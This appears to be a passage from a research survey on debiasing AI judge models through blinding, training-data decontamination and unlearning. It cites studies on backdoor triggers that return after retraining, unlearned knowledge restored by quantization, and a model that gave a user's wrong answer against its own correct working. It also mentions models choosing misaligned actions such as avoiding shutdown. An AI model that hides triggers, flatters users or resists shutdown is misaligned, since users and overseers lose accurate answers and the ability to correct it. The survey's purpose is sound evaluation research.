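Simple placeholders were the worst choice because they lost about as much information as the full cycle but left two thirds of the companies identifiable. Given the score from the original transcript, neither masked score added any detectable information about downgrades.

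To find out how masking lost information, Wu and colleagues had the model score ten credit-risk factors and quote a passage in support of each score. About two fifths of the loss arose because the model cited different passages after masking, and about three fifths because it interpreted the same passages differently. They illustrate the second problem with a layoff of 10,000 employees, which is a sign of trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, either company appears as "FIRM_1" laying off "NUMBER_1" employees.

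These results probably overstate the harm from blinding an AI judge. A credit forecaster benefits from using everything the model has learned about a company, including its reputation, whereas an evaluator testing whether a system deserves its reputation needs to keep that reputation out of the judgment. Numbers are usually part of the evidence, and a judge can't check a calculation that reads "NUMBER_1 plus NUMBER_2 equals NUMBER_3". A sensible default is therefore to mask names and keep numbers, except figures that would identify the system.

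Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the documents that masking has damaged most:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

R is the standardised score for the original document, A is the standardised score for the masked one, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Calculating the gap requires no outcome data. When the gap was one standard deviation above average, the masked score's power to predict downgrades was 37% lower for placeholders and 24% lower for the full cycle.

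When a judge knows a system's reputation, a large gap between the system's masked and unmasked scores could mean that masking removed evidence, bias, or both. An evaluator can separate the two effects by also masking work from a system the judge has never heard of. Suppose masking raises the known system's score by 0.5 points and the unknown system's by 0.2. If the loss of evidence changes both scores equally, the remaining 0.3 points estimate how much the known system's reputation was lowering its score.

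### How style gives the source away

Even perfect masking leaves the author's style intact. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new texts 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers then altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

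| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Removing a text's formatting does little to hide its source, because the word choice still reveals it. Paraphrasing changes the words, but the choice of content reveals the source too. A summary hides more but discards much of what a judge would need to assess.

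Some of these differences may be impossible to avoid. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three small models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier still identified which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

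Many judge models can identify the source of a text without being trained to do so. Dietrich tested models on anonymised analyses of political statements by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. Given the four names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right one 70.4% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on a small sample. With 40 labelled examples in the prompt, Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6% and Llama's only to 38.7%. A small trained classifier did about as well as Claude did with the examples, even on statements it had not seen in training. One clue was that GPT-5.2 kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

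Desai and colleagues gave newer models a harder task, with no list of candidates and no examples. The models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and had to name the company behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fable 5.2 did best on texts from the other eight companies, at 35%. GPT-6.1 Sol identified 59% of the texts from the three large companies and almost none of the rest.

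A judge that misidentifies a system may also give it another system's reputation. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. When these judges named the right company, they usually named an older model, so a blinded judge could penalize a new model for its predecessor's faults. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

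AI models can also identify human authors. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the author for about 60% of texts by people they said they knew well, but for less than 5% of texts by people they said they didn't know. If judges also recognize familiar AI systems more easily, blinding will fail most often for the famous systems whose reputations are most likely to bias a judge.

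Paraphrasing hid these human authors' identities better in peer reviews than in research papers. When Argon rewrote a different set of private peer reviews to disguise their style, Opus 5.5 and Argon's accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Paraphrasing a paper doesn't change its subject, which already narrows down who wrote it.

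### Whether judges use these clues without being asked

Sun and colleagues' classifier shows that a text contains enough information to identify its source, and experiments by Dietrich and by Desai and colleagues show that some models can identify the source when asked. A judge may not do this while grading, and none of the three studies measured whether recognising a source changed a score.

The closest evidence comes from Mahbub and Feng, who studied whether judges favour their own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then compared its own answer with a rival's, without labels. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which answer it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges were more likely to prefer the answers they recognised as their own (r = 0.63).

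The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Human raters found the altered answers equal in quality to the originals. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so lower quality doesn't explain the change.

A more thorough disguise increased the bias instead of reducing it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. Without a difference in style, they seem to have relied on which answer they agreed with. Removing that clue would require changing the answer itself.

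Blinding may also have less bias to remove than these comparisons suggest. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its wrong answer again because it finds the question hard, not because it wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the reading test that Mahbub and Feng used, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges gave their own wrong answers a slightly lower chance than other models' wrong answers. Across the paper's reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance with this control.

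These experiments concern a judge's preference for its own work. None of them tested whether a judge that recognises a rival's style without saying so is influenced by the rival's reputation when scoring, which is what an evaluator worried about prior exposure most needs to know.

### Testing a blind

The simplest way to test whether blinding worked is to ask the judge to guess each text's source and compare its accuracy with chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.4% in Dietrich's four-way test. Corrected for lucky guesses, as with a recognition probe, this score means that it recognised about (0.704 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 61%, of the texts. In a small sample, however, a judge can beat chance by luck. With 100 texts divided equally among four systems, a judge that recognises nothing should get about 25 right, but will get 34 or more right about 3% of the time.

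The evaluator should run the test on the same model that does the grading, because models differ so much in this ability. Wu and colleagues' 9.04% is the rate for GPT-4o-mini, and a late-2026 model might name many more of the companies. The evaluator should also ask for the guess in a separate conversation, so that the question about authorship doesn't influence the grading.

If the judge could work out which systems are under evaluation, it should get a list of them to choose from. In a sample of 2,000 of the conference reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Each system should contribute the same number of texts, or a judge that always gives the most common name will appear to recognise many texts.

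The result gives a rough estimate of how much bias could remain after masking. Suppose a label swap shows that A's name lowers scores by 0.4 points. If the judge recognises 61% of A's masked work while grading, and penalises it as heavily as work with A's name on it, A's masked work would still lose about 0.24 points on average. The actual loss could be smaller, because the judge may not identify the author unless asked to.

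Chance-level accuracy at guessing authors is reassuring but not conclusive, because the judge's wrong guesses can follow a pattern. If it attributes all of B's work to A, and A has a bad reputation, it may give B lower scores. The evaluator should therefore record which names the judge guesses as well as how often it is right.

### Hiding the correct answer

Hiding the author doesn't help when the concern is that a judge knows the answer to a benchmark question. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) propose auditing a model's reasoning with a second language model that isn't given the correct answer. The auditor checks whether the reasoning is logical, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the model considered alternatives, and whether causal claims rest on the right kind of evidence. The model then revises its answer in response to the criticism.

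In one experiment, Chang and Geng gave models 500 school arithmetic problems along with a confident but wrong hint. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.2% of the problems without the hint, 90.2% with it, and 96.6% after a firmly worded audit. In one case it correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 to match the user's suggestion. The auditor could point out the contradiction without knowing which number was right. Some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt, since the unaudited models answered only once.

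The audit can't catch reasoning that is consistent but wrong. Every model failed on 51 problems about cause and effect, whichever version of the audit was used. The results also depend on the strength of the judge. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same set of responses to criticism, GPT-4o judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 put the figure at 33.3%.

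Withholding the answer key also doesn't guarantee that the auditor has no access to the answer. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, a public benchmark, and GPT-4o, the usual auditor, could have solved them or memorized them in training. To test whether the auditor checks only the reasoning, an evaluator could give it valid reasoning from a false premise, such as that a week has eight days. An auditor that checks only the reasoning should accept the conclusion, while one that relies on outside knowledge may reject it.

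## Keeping the material out of the judge's training data

Decontamination removes specified material from the data before training, so the judge never learns it, whereas instructions and blinding leave the judge's knowledge in place. The closest court remedies are limiting what the press may report and sequestering jurors, which means housing them together and controlling what they read during the trial. These don't help with a juror who already knows about the case, just as decontamination doesn't help once a model has been trained. A developer has more control than a court because it chooses every document the model trains on, but it has to find the relevant ones among hundreds of millions.

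### Matching words

The usual method is to look for sequences of words that a training document shares with a benchmark question. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, gives a simple score for this:

overlap = word sequences the document shares with the question / all word sequences in the question

NVIDIA uses sequences of 8 and 13 words. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A train leaves Leeds at noon and travels north at 60 miles per hour. How far has it gone by half past two?" It has 23 words and therefore 16 overlapping eight-word sequences.

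| Text in the training data | Shared sequences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, word for word | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| The same question with "south" instead of "north" | 8 of 16 | 0.5 |
| "Setting off from Leeds at 12:00, a northbound train covers 60 miles every hour. What distance has it covered at 2:30?" | 0 of 16 | 0 |

If each text is followed by the answer, 150 miles, a model can learn the answer just as well from the third text as from the first. Comparing two-word sequences would find three matches out of 22 ("Leeds at", "60 miles" and "has it"), but phrases this short also appear in unrelated text.

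Training on paraphrased test items can greatly raise a model's score. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark this way. Yet many developers still rely on word matching to find test items in training data, which can miss paraphrases. Xu and colleagues say this is because pretraining data often exceeds a trillion tokens, so a more thorough check uses a lot of computing power without improving the model.

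### Matching meaning, then asking a model

A paraphrase is easier to catch with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction. The reworded train question should score highly, but so might a quite different question about a train, because embeddings also reflect topic and style.

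Some developers combine the two methods. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies, then for partial matches eight words at a time, and finally for similar meanings. NVIDIA adds a language model that makes the final decision:

1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement and strip out any standard text that recurs across the dataset.
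2. Compare the sample with every benchmark question by wording and by meaning, and shortlist the closest matches for each question.
3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 label each shortlisted pair and rate from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
4. Remove the sample if it has a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

The table applies NVIDIA's labels to the train question.

| Label | Example in the training data | Contaminating? |
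|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The same question with minor edits | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The reworded version above | Yes |
| Answer leakage | A longer problem that needs the train's distance at half past two as one of its steps | Yes |
| Method leakage | The same problem with a different speed and times | Yes |
| Style overlap | A problem about the number of seats on a train | No |
| No contamination | An unrelated text | No |

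NVIDIA checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Some of those problems had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for something different, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A model trained on such a sample still learns the answer, even though the sample shares almost no word sequences with the original problem.

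To see what each method misses, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, such as cropping, translating and paraphrasing them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, matching by words found 26.3% of the altered questions, matching by meaning found 61.2%, and the language model found 87.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of short science questions, the language model found 79.1%. It wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. In practice it would find fewer altered questions, because it checks only the pairs that the other two methods shortlist.

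This check examines only problem statements, so it could miss a sample that contains a benchmark's model answers or human scores, which a model working as a judge could copy. NVIDIA's list also leaves out JudgeBench, a widely used test for judges, but it includes MMLU-Pro, the source of many JudgeBench questions. Removing copies of MMLU-Pro questions therefore gives JudgeBench some indirect protection.

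Other developers seem to do far less. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, four open base models answered benchmark questions and then kept writing, sometimes reproducing other test items in full with their reference answers. For HumanEval, a programming test, the share of items reproduced ranged from 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base to 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. A judge trained from an open base model has already been exposed to any test material the developer left in the training data.

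### Marker strings and private items

Benchmark authors can make filtering easier by putting a marker string in every file. The marker is a long random code that appears nowhere else, and it comes with a request to keep any document containing it out of training data. A developer can find these files with one exact search. But developers can ignore the request, and the marker is lost when someone copies a question into a forum post or lecture notes.

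Such copies are common. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, an older exam-style test. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained both the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The true figure is probably higher, since this search would miss most paraphrases.

Keeping the items private is safer, but Angulo and colleagues argue that this blocks only one of five ways answers reach a model. The model may still have trained on the documents the items came from, learned how an event turned out, or become so familiar with a type of question that it can skip the reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test. If a law school wrote private grading exercises based on published court opinions, for example, a judge model trained on those opinions would still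 have learned who won.

Private items also have to stay private while in use. An evaluator who sends them to a commercial judge is trusting the provider not to train on them.

### Why reputations are harder to filter

All these methods need specific text to search for, such as the original wording of a benchmark question. A system's reputation is spread over news stories, forum complaints, research papers and other models' outputs, which rarely share wording. Journalists also have no reason to put marker strings in their articles.

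A developer could remove every document that names the system. This would also delete the system's technical documentation and neutral test results, and it would miss posts that criticize the system without naming it, such as a complaint about "Google's new model". The developer would have to know before training which systems the judge will later assess. Removing a whole topic avoids some of these problems, and two experiments show what that involves.

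### Removing a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless.

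The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of the unwanted knowledge. Further training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, which is encouraging for judges because developers often make them by training a general model further.

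The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. A judge never trained on anything about system A could likewise be swayed by a news story from a search tool or by A's description of itself in a transcript, so its evaluator would still need to blind it.

Unlike hazardous biology, which is mostly fact, a reputation is partly an attitude. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied something closer to a reputation. They filtered out discussion of AI itself, including stories about evil machines, using a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

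| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI systems therefore affects its own behavior. It may also affect how the model grades other AI systems, but Tice and colleagues did not test that. The 31% does not measure how much influence the filter missed, because even a model that had never read about AI would have to pick one of the two actions.

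Tice and colleagues found that adding favourable documents worked much better than filtering, but this approach is poorly suited to fixing a judge. They wanted as much good behaviour as possible, whereas a judge needs to be accurate. A judge trained on thousands of documents praising system A would probably just have a new bias. To offset A's bad reputation by the right amount, the developer would need to know how good A is, which is what the evaluation is meant to measure.

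A filter this broad could also remove knowledge that a judge needs. A model that has read nothing about how AI systems cheat on tests may fail to recognise cheating in a transcript. Under the forensic test, a judge may use expertise but not reputation, and this filter would remove both.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Even a perfect filter for content might not be enough if another model wrote the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

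1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a "student" copy of the model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before, although its training data never mentioned them. If opinions of AI systems transferred the same way, a judge could acquire a teacher's dislike of system A from text that never mentions A, and searching the text for A's name would not reveal the problem.

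But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. An evaluator's grading prompt will usually differ from the prompts in the training data, so a judge seems unlikely to pick up a strong bias this way. The effect may not be fragile in every case, since the original experiments also found it in OpenAI models whose training method is not public.

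A teacher's opinions could reach a judge more easily through ordinary text, such as a worked answer that calls one company's models unreliable. Developers now use a lot of text written by other models. For instance, NVIDIA had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write reasoning examples for Nemotron 3.5 Super. NVIDIA decontaminated this material by searching it for benchmark questions, not for opinions about AI systems.

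### Who can use this remedy

Only a model's developer can filter its training data. Someone who rents a commercial judge can ask what the developer removed, but usually can't check the answer. Training a filtered judge from scratch is beyond most evaluators. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and their models were far smaller than a leading judge.

Developers also have a conflict of interest when the material can affect reputations. A company that removes criticism of AI systems from its training data decides what counts as criticism, and it could remove criticism of its own products more thoroughly than criticism of its rivals'. Removing benchmark items is less of a problem, because outsiders can check a published list of removed items against the benchmark.

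Evaluators can still keep their own test items, human scores and audit scenarios private, put marker strings in whatever they publish, and write new items for each round of testing.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge, Tice and colleagues measured behaviour, and NVIDIA measured how many altered questions its pipeline caught. None of them measured how filtering affects a judge's verdicts. Research on contamination and research on judges have largely developed separately, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats them as two streams of evidence.

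Tice and colleagues have released models that would suit a first test, including one trained on data with discussion of AI and one trained by the same procedure with that discussion filtered out. Researchers could have both models grade the same transcripts, first without labels and then under the names of well-known AI systems. If the names changed the unfiltered model's scores more than the filtered model's, the difference would estimate how much of the label effect comes from reading about AI. Models of this size are weak graders, though, and a single pair would give a noisy estimate. The comparison would also measure the effect of removing all discussion of AI, much more than a developer would remove to keep one system's reputation from affecting a judge.

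## Removing what the judge has already learned

Filtering training data only helps before training, and most evaluators start with a judge that is already trained. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on specified material. The closest court remedy is delay, which gives jurors time to forget. In Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's experiment, delay weakened the effect of factual publicity but not of emotional publicity. Unlearning could similarly remove the facts about a system but leave the judge biased for or against it.

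### The standard to meet

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for several different aims, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should have one strict meaning. Let D be all the training data and F the forget set, meaning the part to remove. Exact unlearning requires:

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Both sides are distributions because training involves chance, so even two models retrained on the same data will differ a little. Large models can rarely meet this standard exactly, so approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below a chosen limit.

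Unlearning should make the judge behave as if it had been retrained without the documents being removed (the forget set), and the verdict shift relies on the same comparison. A retrained model may still know a fact because other documents mention it, in which case an unlearned model that refuses to discuss the fact fails the standard. If a developer deletes one magazine's reviews of system A, the judge should keep whatever it learned about A elsewhere. To remove A's reputation, the developer has to include everything that conveyed it in the forget set, and that material is as hard to find after training as before.

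### What the methods change

Many methods continue training the finished model so as to minimise:

loss on material to keep − λ × loss on material to forget

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the minus sign trains the model to predict the unwanted material worse. λ sets the weight of this second term. Without the first term, training can destroy the model's other abilities.

The table lists the main families, with a likely problem for a judge.

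| Family | What it changes | Likely problem for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the material | Makes the original wording less probable | The same opinion may survive in other words |
| Training towards refusal | Makes "I don't know" the usual reply to questions about the material | A request for a score may not trigger the refusal |
| Training towards substitute answers | Overwrites a claim with a different one | The substitute may create a new bias |
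| Disturbing internal representations | Scrambles the model's internal signals on the topic | The judge may grade A's work erratically |
| Adjusting the output | Changes word probabilities as the model writes, leaving the weights alone | The knowledge is still there if the adjustment fails |

Developers usually test unlearning methods by asking the model about the deleted material, but a wrong answer is weak evidence of success. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 methods, points out that a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test could mean the knowledge is gone, the model merely ranks the options differently, or it can no longer write coherent text.

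Knowledge can also survive in a form the test doesn't cover. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that training a model to forget one form of a fact often leaves equivalent forms largely intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether a forgotten fact can be inferred from related facts the model kept. For example, a judge that no longer recalls a scandal at A's developer might still recall the developer's apology and infer the scandal from it.

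### Forgetting that compression undoes

Many people run open models in compressed form to save memory. Quantization, the usual method, rounds each weight to one of a few levels. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured how this affects versions of a Llama 2 model that had unlearned a set of BBC News articles. The unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before compression, but had about 54% after compression to 4 bits per weight. Zhang and colleagues first reported this recovery in 2024.

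Wang and colleagues describe these percentages as knowledge, but they match the paper's scores for reproducing articles word for word. Its scores for answering questions about the articles are more relevant to a judge.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the articles | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Unlearned (average of four methods) | 34.7 | 51.5 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |

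At full precision, the unlearned models look almost the same as the retrained one. After compression they are much closer to the exposed one.

Rounding could undo unlearning if the changes to the weights are small. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7, so 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.7 / (2³ − 1) = 0.1. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and compression erases the change. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.0055 and the change survives, which fits earlier findings that 8-bit compression does little harm to unlearning. Wang and colleagues give the more general explanation that unlearning settles on weights where a small disturbance in any of several directions brings the old behaviour back.

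Compression also restored knowledge that the methods had accidentally damaged. The average score on articles the models were supposed to retain rose from 32.3 to 47.6. An evaluator should therefore test a judge in the exact form that will do the grading.

### Forgotten questions in a new order

Changing only the test can reveal knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train models that read both images and text, then made the models unlearn 100 of the questions. In one experiment, the models had first learned each question with its options in several orders. The researchers took the science questions that the models got wrong after unlearning and rearranged the options. The models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6%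 for a model retrained without those questions.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The retrained model got only 18 of the 100 questions wrong, so its 6% represents one question. On a second benchmark, the rates were 9% and 7%, and models trained on only one order of the options showed no consistent sign of hidden knowledge.

The same results show why the retrained model is a better target than zero accuracy on the forgotten questions. In the main experiments, models that had never trained on those questions answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, so an unlearned model that got them all wrong would have lost far more than it gained from exposure. Khan and colleagues also excluded the models that unlearning had badly damaged and compared the remaining 170 with retrained ones. Unlearning had moved 78% of them closer to the retrained model's scores, but 94% had internal signals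 farther from the retrained model's than before unlearning.

### Traces inside the model

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this mismatch in image classifiers. They removed one class of image, such as one kind of animal, and compared the results with ten models retrained without it. Five of the seven removal methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, the same as retraining. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar each model's internal representations of those images were to those of the ten retrained models. Another retrained model scored 0.80, the original model 0.58, and the models produced by the five methods between 0.02 and 0.63.

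A low score doesn't prove that knowledge of the class remains, because damage to the model would also lower it. Training the model again gives more direct evidence. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) taught image classifiers to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contained a hidden trigger. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the trigger. A single training step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger restored it to between 76% and 100%. In a model that had never learned the trigger, the success rate after the same step was 1% to 2%.

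Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that testing a model's outputs alone cannot show that information is gone from it. For any model, they can construct another that gives the same output for every input but still holds all the original's internal features, disconnected from the output.

A disconnected trace like this would not bias a judge, because the judge would give the same verdicts without it. But later training or compressing the judge could reconnect the trace. A real evaluation also covers only a small sample of inputs, and a trace that has no effect on those might affect others.

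### Whether retraining can be matched at all

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, identify a more basic obstacle, which is that developers train models in stages and the order of the stages affects the result of unlearning. Suppose two models learn from datasets A and B in opposite orders, then unlearn the same material by the same method. If the method uses only that material and ignores each model's training history, the models can end up very different, so they can't both match the same retrained model.

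Yu and colleagues prove this for linear regression with more adjustable parameters than the data can pin down. Under gradient ascent, which repeatedly raises the loss on the forget set, the distance between the two models' predictions eventually satisfies:

distance ≥ c × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Here t is the number of unlearning steps, and c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and on how the models differed at the start. The distance therefore grows exponentially.

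We can learn little about practice from the proof alone, because enough gradient ascent will wreck a language model anyway and developers stop early. In more informative experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four datasets in different orders, varying the position of the one that taught refusals, and then had the models unlearn the refusals. After one pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. The accuracy lost on arithmetic problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training.

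The result suggests that a removal method that worked on one judge may not work on another with a different training history, and outsiders rarely know that history. It does not cover methods with formal guarantees, training designed to make later deletion easier, or methods that also train on material the judge should retain, as many practical methods do.

### Why a judge needs the stricter standard

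Suppressing a chatbot's output may be enough for a company that wants it to stop repeating private data. But a judge can act on a claim without repeating it. If it has read that system A is dishonest, it can mark down an ambiguous answer from A without mentioning honesty.

Yoon and colleagues call behaviour a "derived capability" when it comes from training on the forget set but extends beyond the examples in it. Their main example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked mathematics. It could refuse to repeat those solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. A judge's habit of reading A's work harshly would be an undesirable derived capability. Data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to cause a hidden behaviour, provides a test of whether unlearning can remove such effects. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues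 in which existing methods often failed this test.

*CAFÉ* (2025) measures a similar gap in models that make predictions from people's characteristics. After researchers retrained one model without education as an input, changing only the education entry had no effect on its predictions. Yet education kept an estimated 32% of its earlier influence, because it also affects other inputs, such as occupation. Likewise, a judge retrained without any articles about A would satisfy the strict definition of unlearning, but it could still unfairly mark A down because of what it learned about A's developer.

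In another *CAFÉ* test, by contrast, researchers could tell from a model's internal signals which hospital an image came from, even though the hospital did not drive the model's predictions.

### Changing a judgement

One finance experiment does test a judgement. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's weights alone and adjust its output with two small models, one fine-tuned on the material to forget and the other on material to retain. For each possible next word, one version of the method calculates:

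adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability, p comes from the small model trained on the unwanted material, q comes from the other small model, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 6 and a 40% probability to a score of 8. If p is the same, q is 40% for a 6 and 60% for an 8, and α is 1, the adjusted probabilities are 40% for a 6 and 60% for an 8.

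Merchant and Levy had Gemma 3 27B pick two stocks in each of several industries. The fortunes of two airlines, Southwest and United, had reversed, but the model's choices seemed to reflect their older reputations. The researchers trained two small models, one on reports about the airlines from 2014 to 2016 and the other on reports from 2022 to 2024. Using these to adjust the large model changed its picks in the intended direction.

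So the method can affect a decision as well as recall. But there was no model that had never read the older reports for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the correction was too small or too large. The method can also produce noise when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. For an evaluator with an open judge, it takes little compute because only the small models need training.

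### The three-copy test

To find out whether unlearning removes bias from a judge, researchers would need three copies of it:

1. An exposed copy, trained on documents that criticise an invented system, A.
2. An unlearned copy, made by applying the method to the exposed copy.
3. A never-exposed copy, trained in the same way but with an equal number of documents about something else.

The exposed, unlearned and never-exposed copies would all grade the same transcripts under A's name. If their average scores were 6.1, 6.6 and 6.8 respectively, unlearning would have reduced the verdict shift from −0.7 to −0.2, measured against the never-exposed copy. Researchers should train several never-exposed copies to see how much scores vary by chance. They should also apply unlearning to one of those copies to check whether it makes even an unexposed judge more lenient.

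None of the studies above runs this test on a judge. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) evaluates unlearning by its effect on a model's decisions, but the task is to classify what users want, and the paper states that its experiments do not establish that pretraining knowledge was removed. The closest match is *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026), which tests models that take exams. Sun, Zhan and Gales trained Llama-3.2-3B on half of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. They trained a second copy, never exposed to that half, on the other half, so that both had the same practice at this kind of question.

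| Copy or remedy | Accuracy on exposed half | Average error in the right answer's probability | Accuracy on other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 43.4% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Exposed | 60.6% | 0.231 | 42.2% |
| Exposed, with questions reworded and options reordered | 51.8% | 0.230 | 41.5% |
| Exposed, with output corrected | 43.7% | 0.148 | 30.0% |
| Unlearned | 52.1% | 0.166 | 33.3% |

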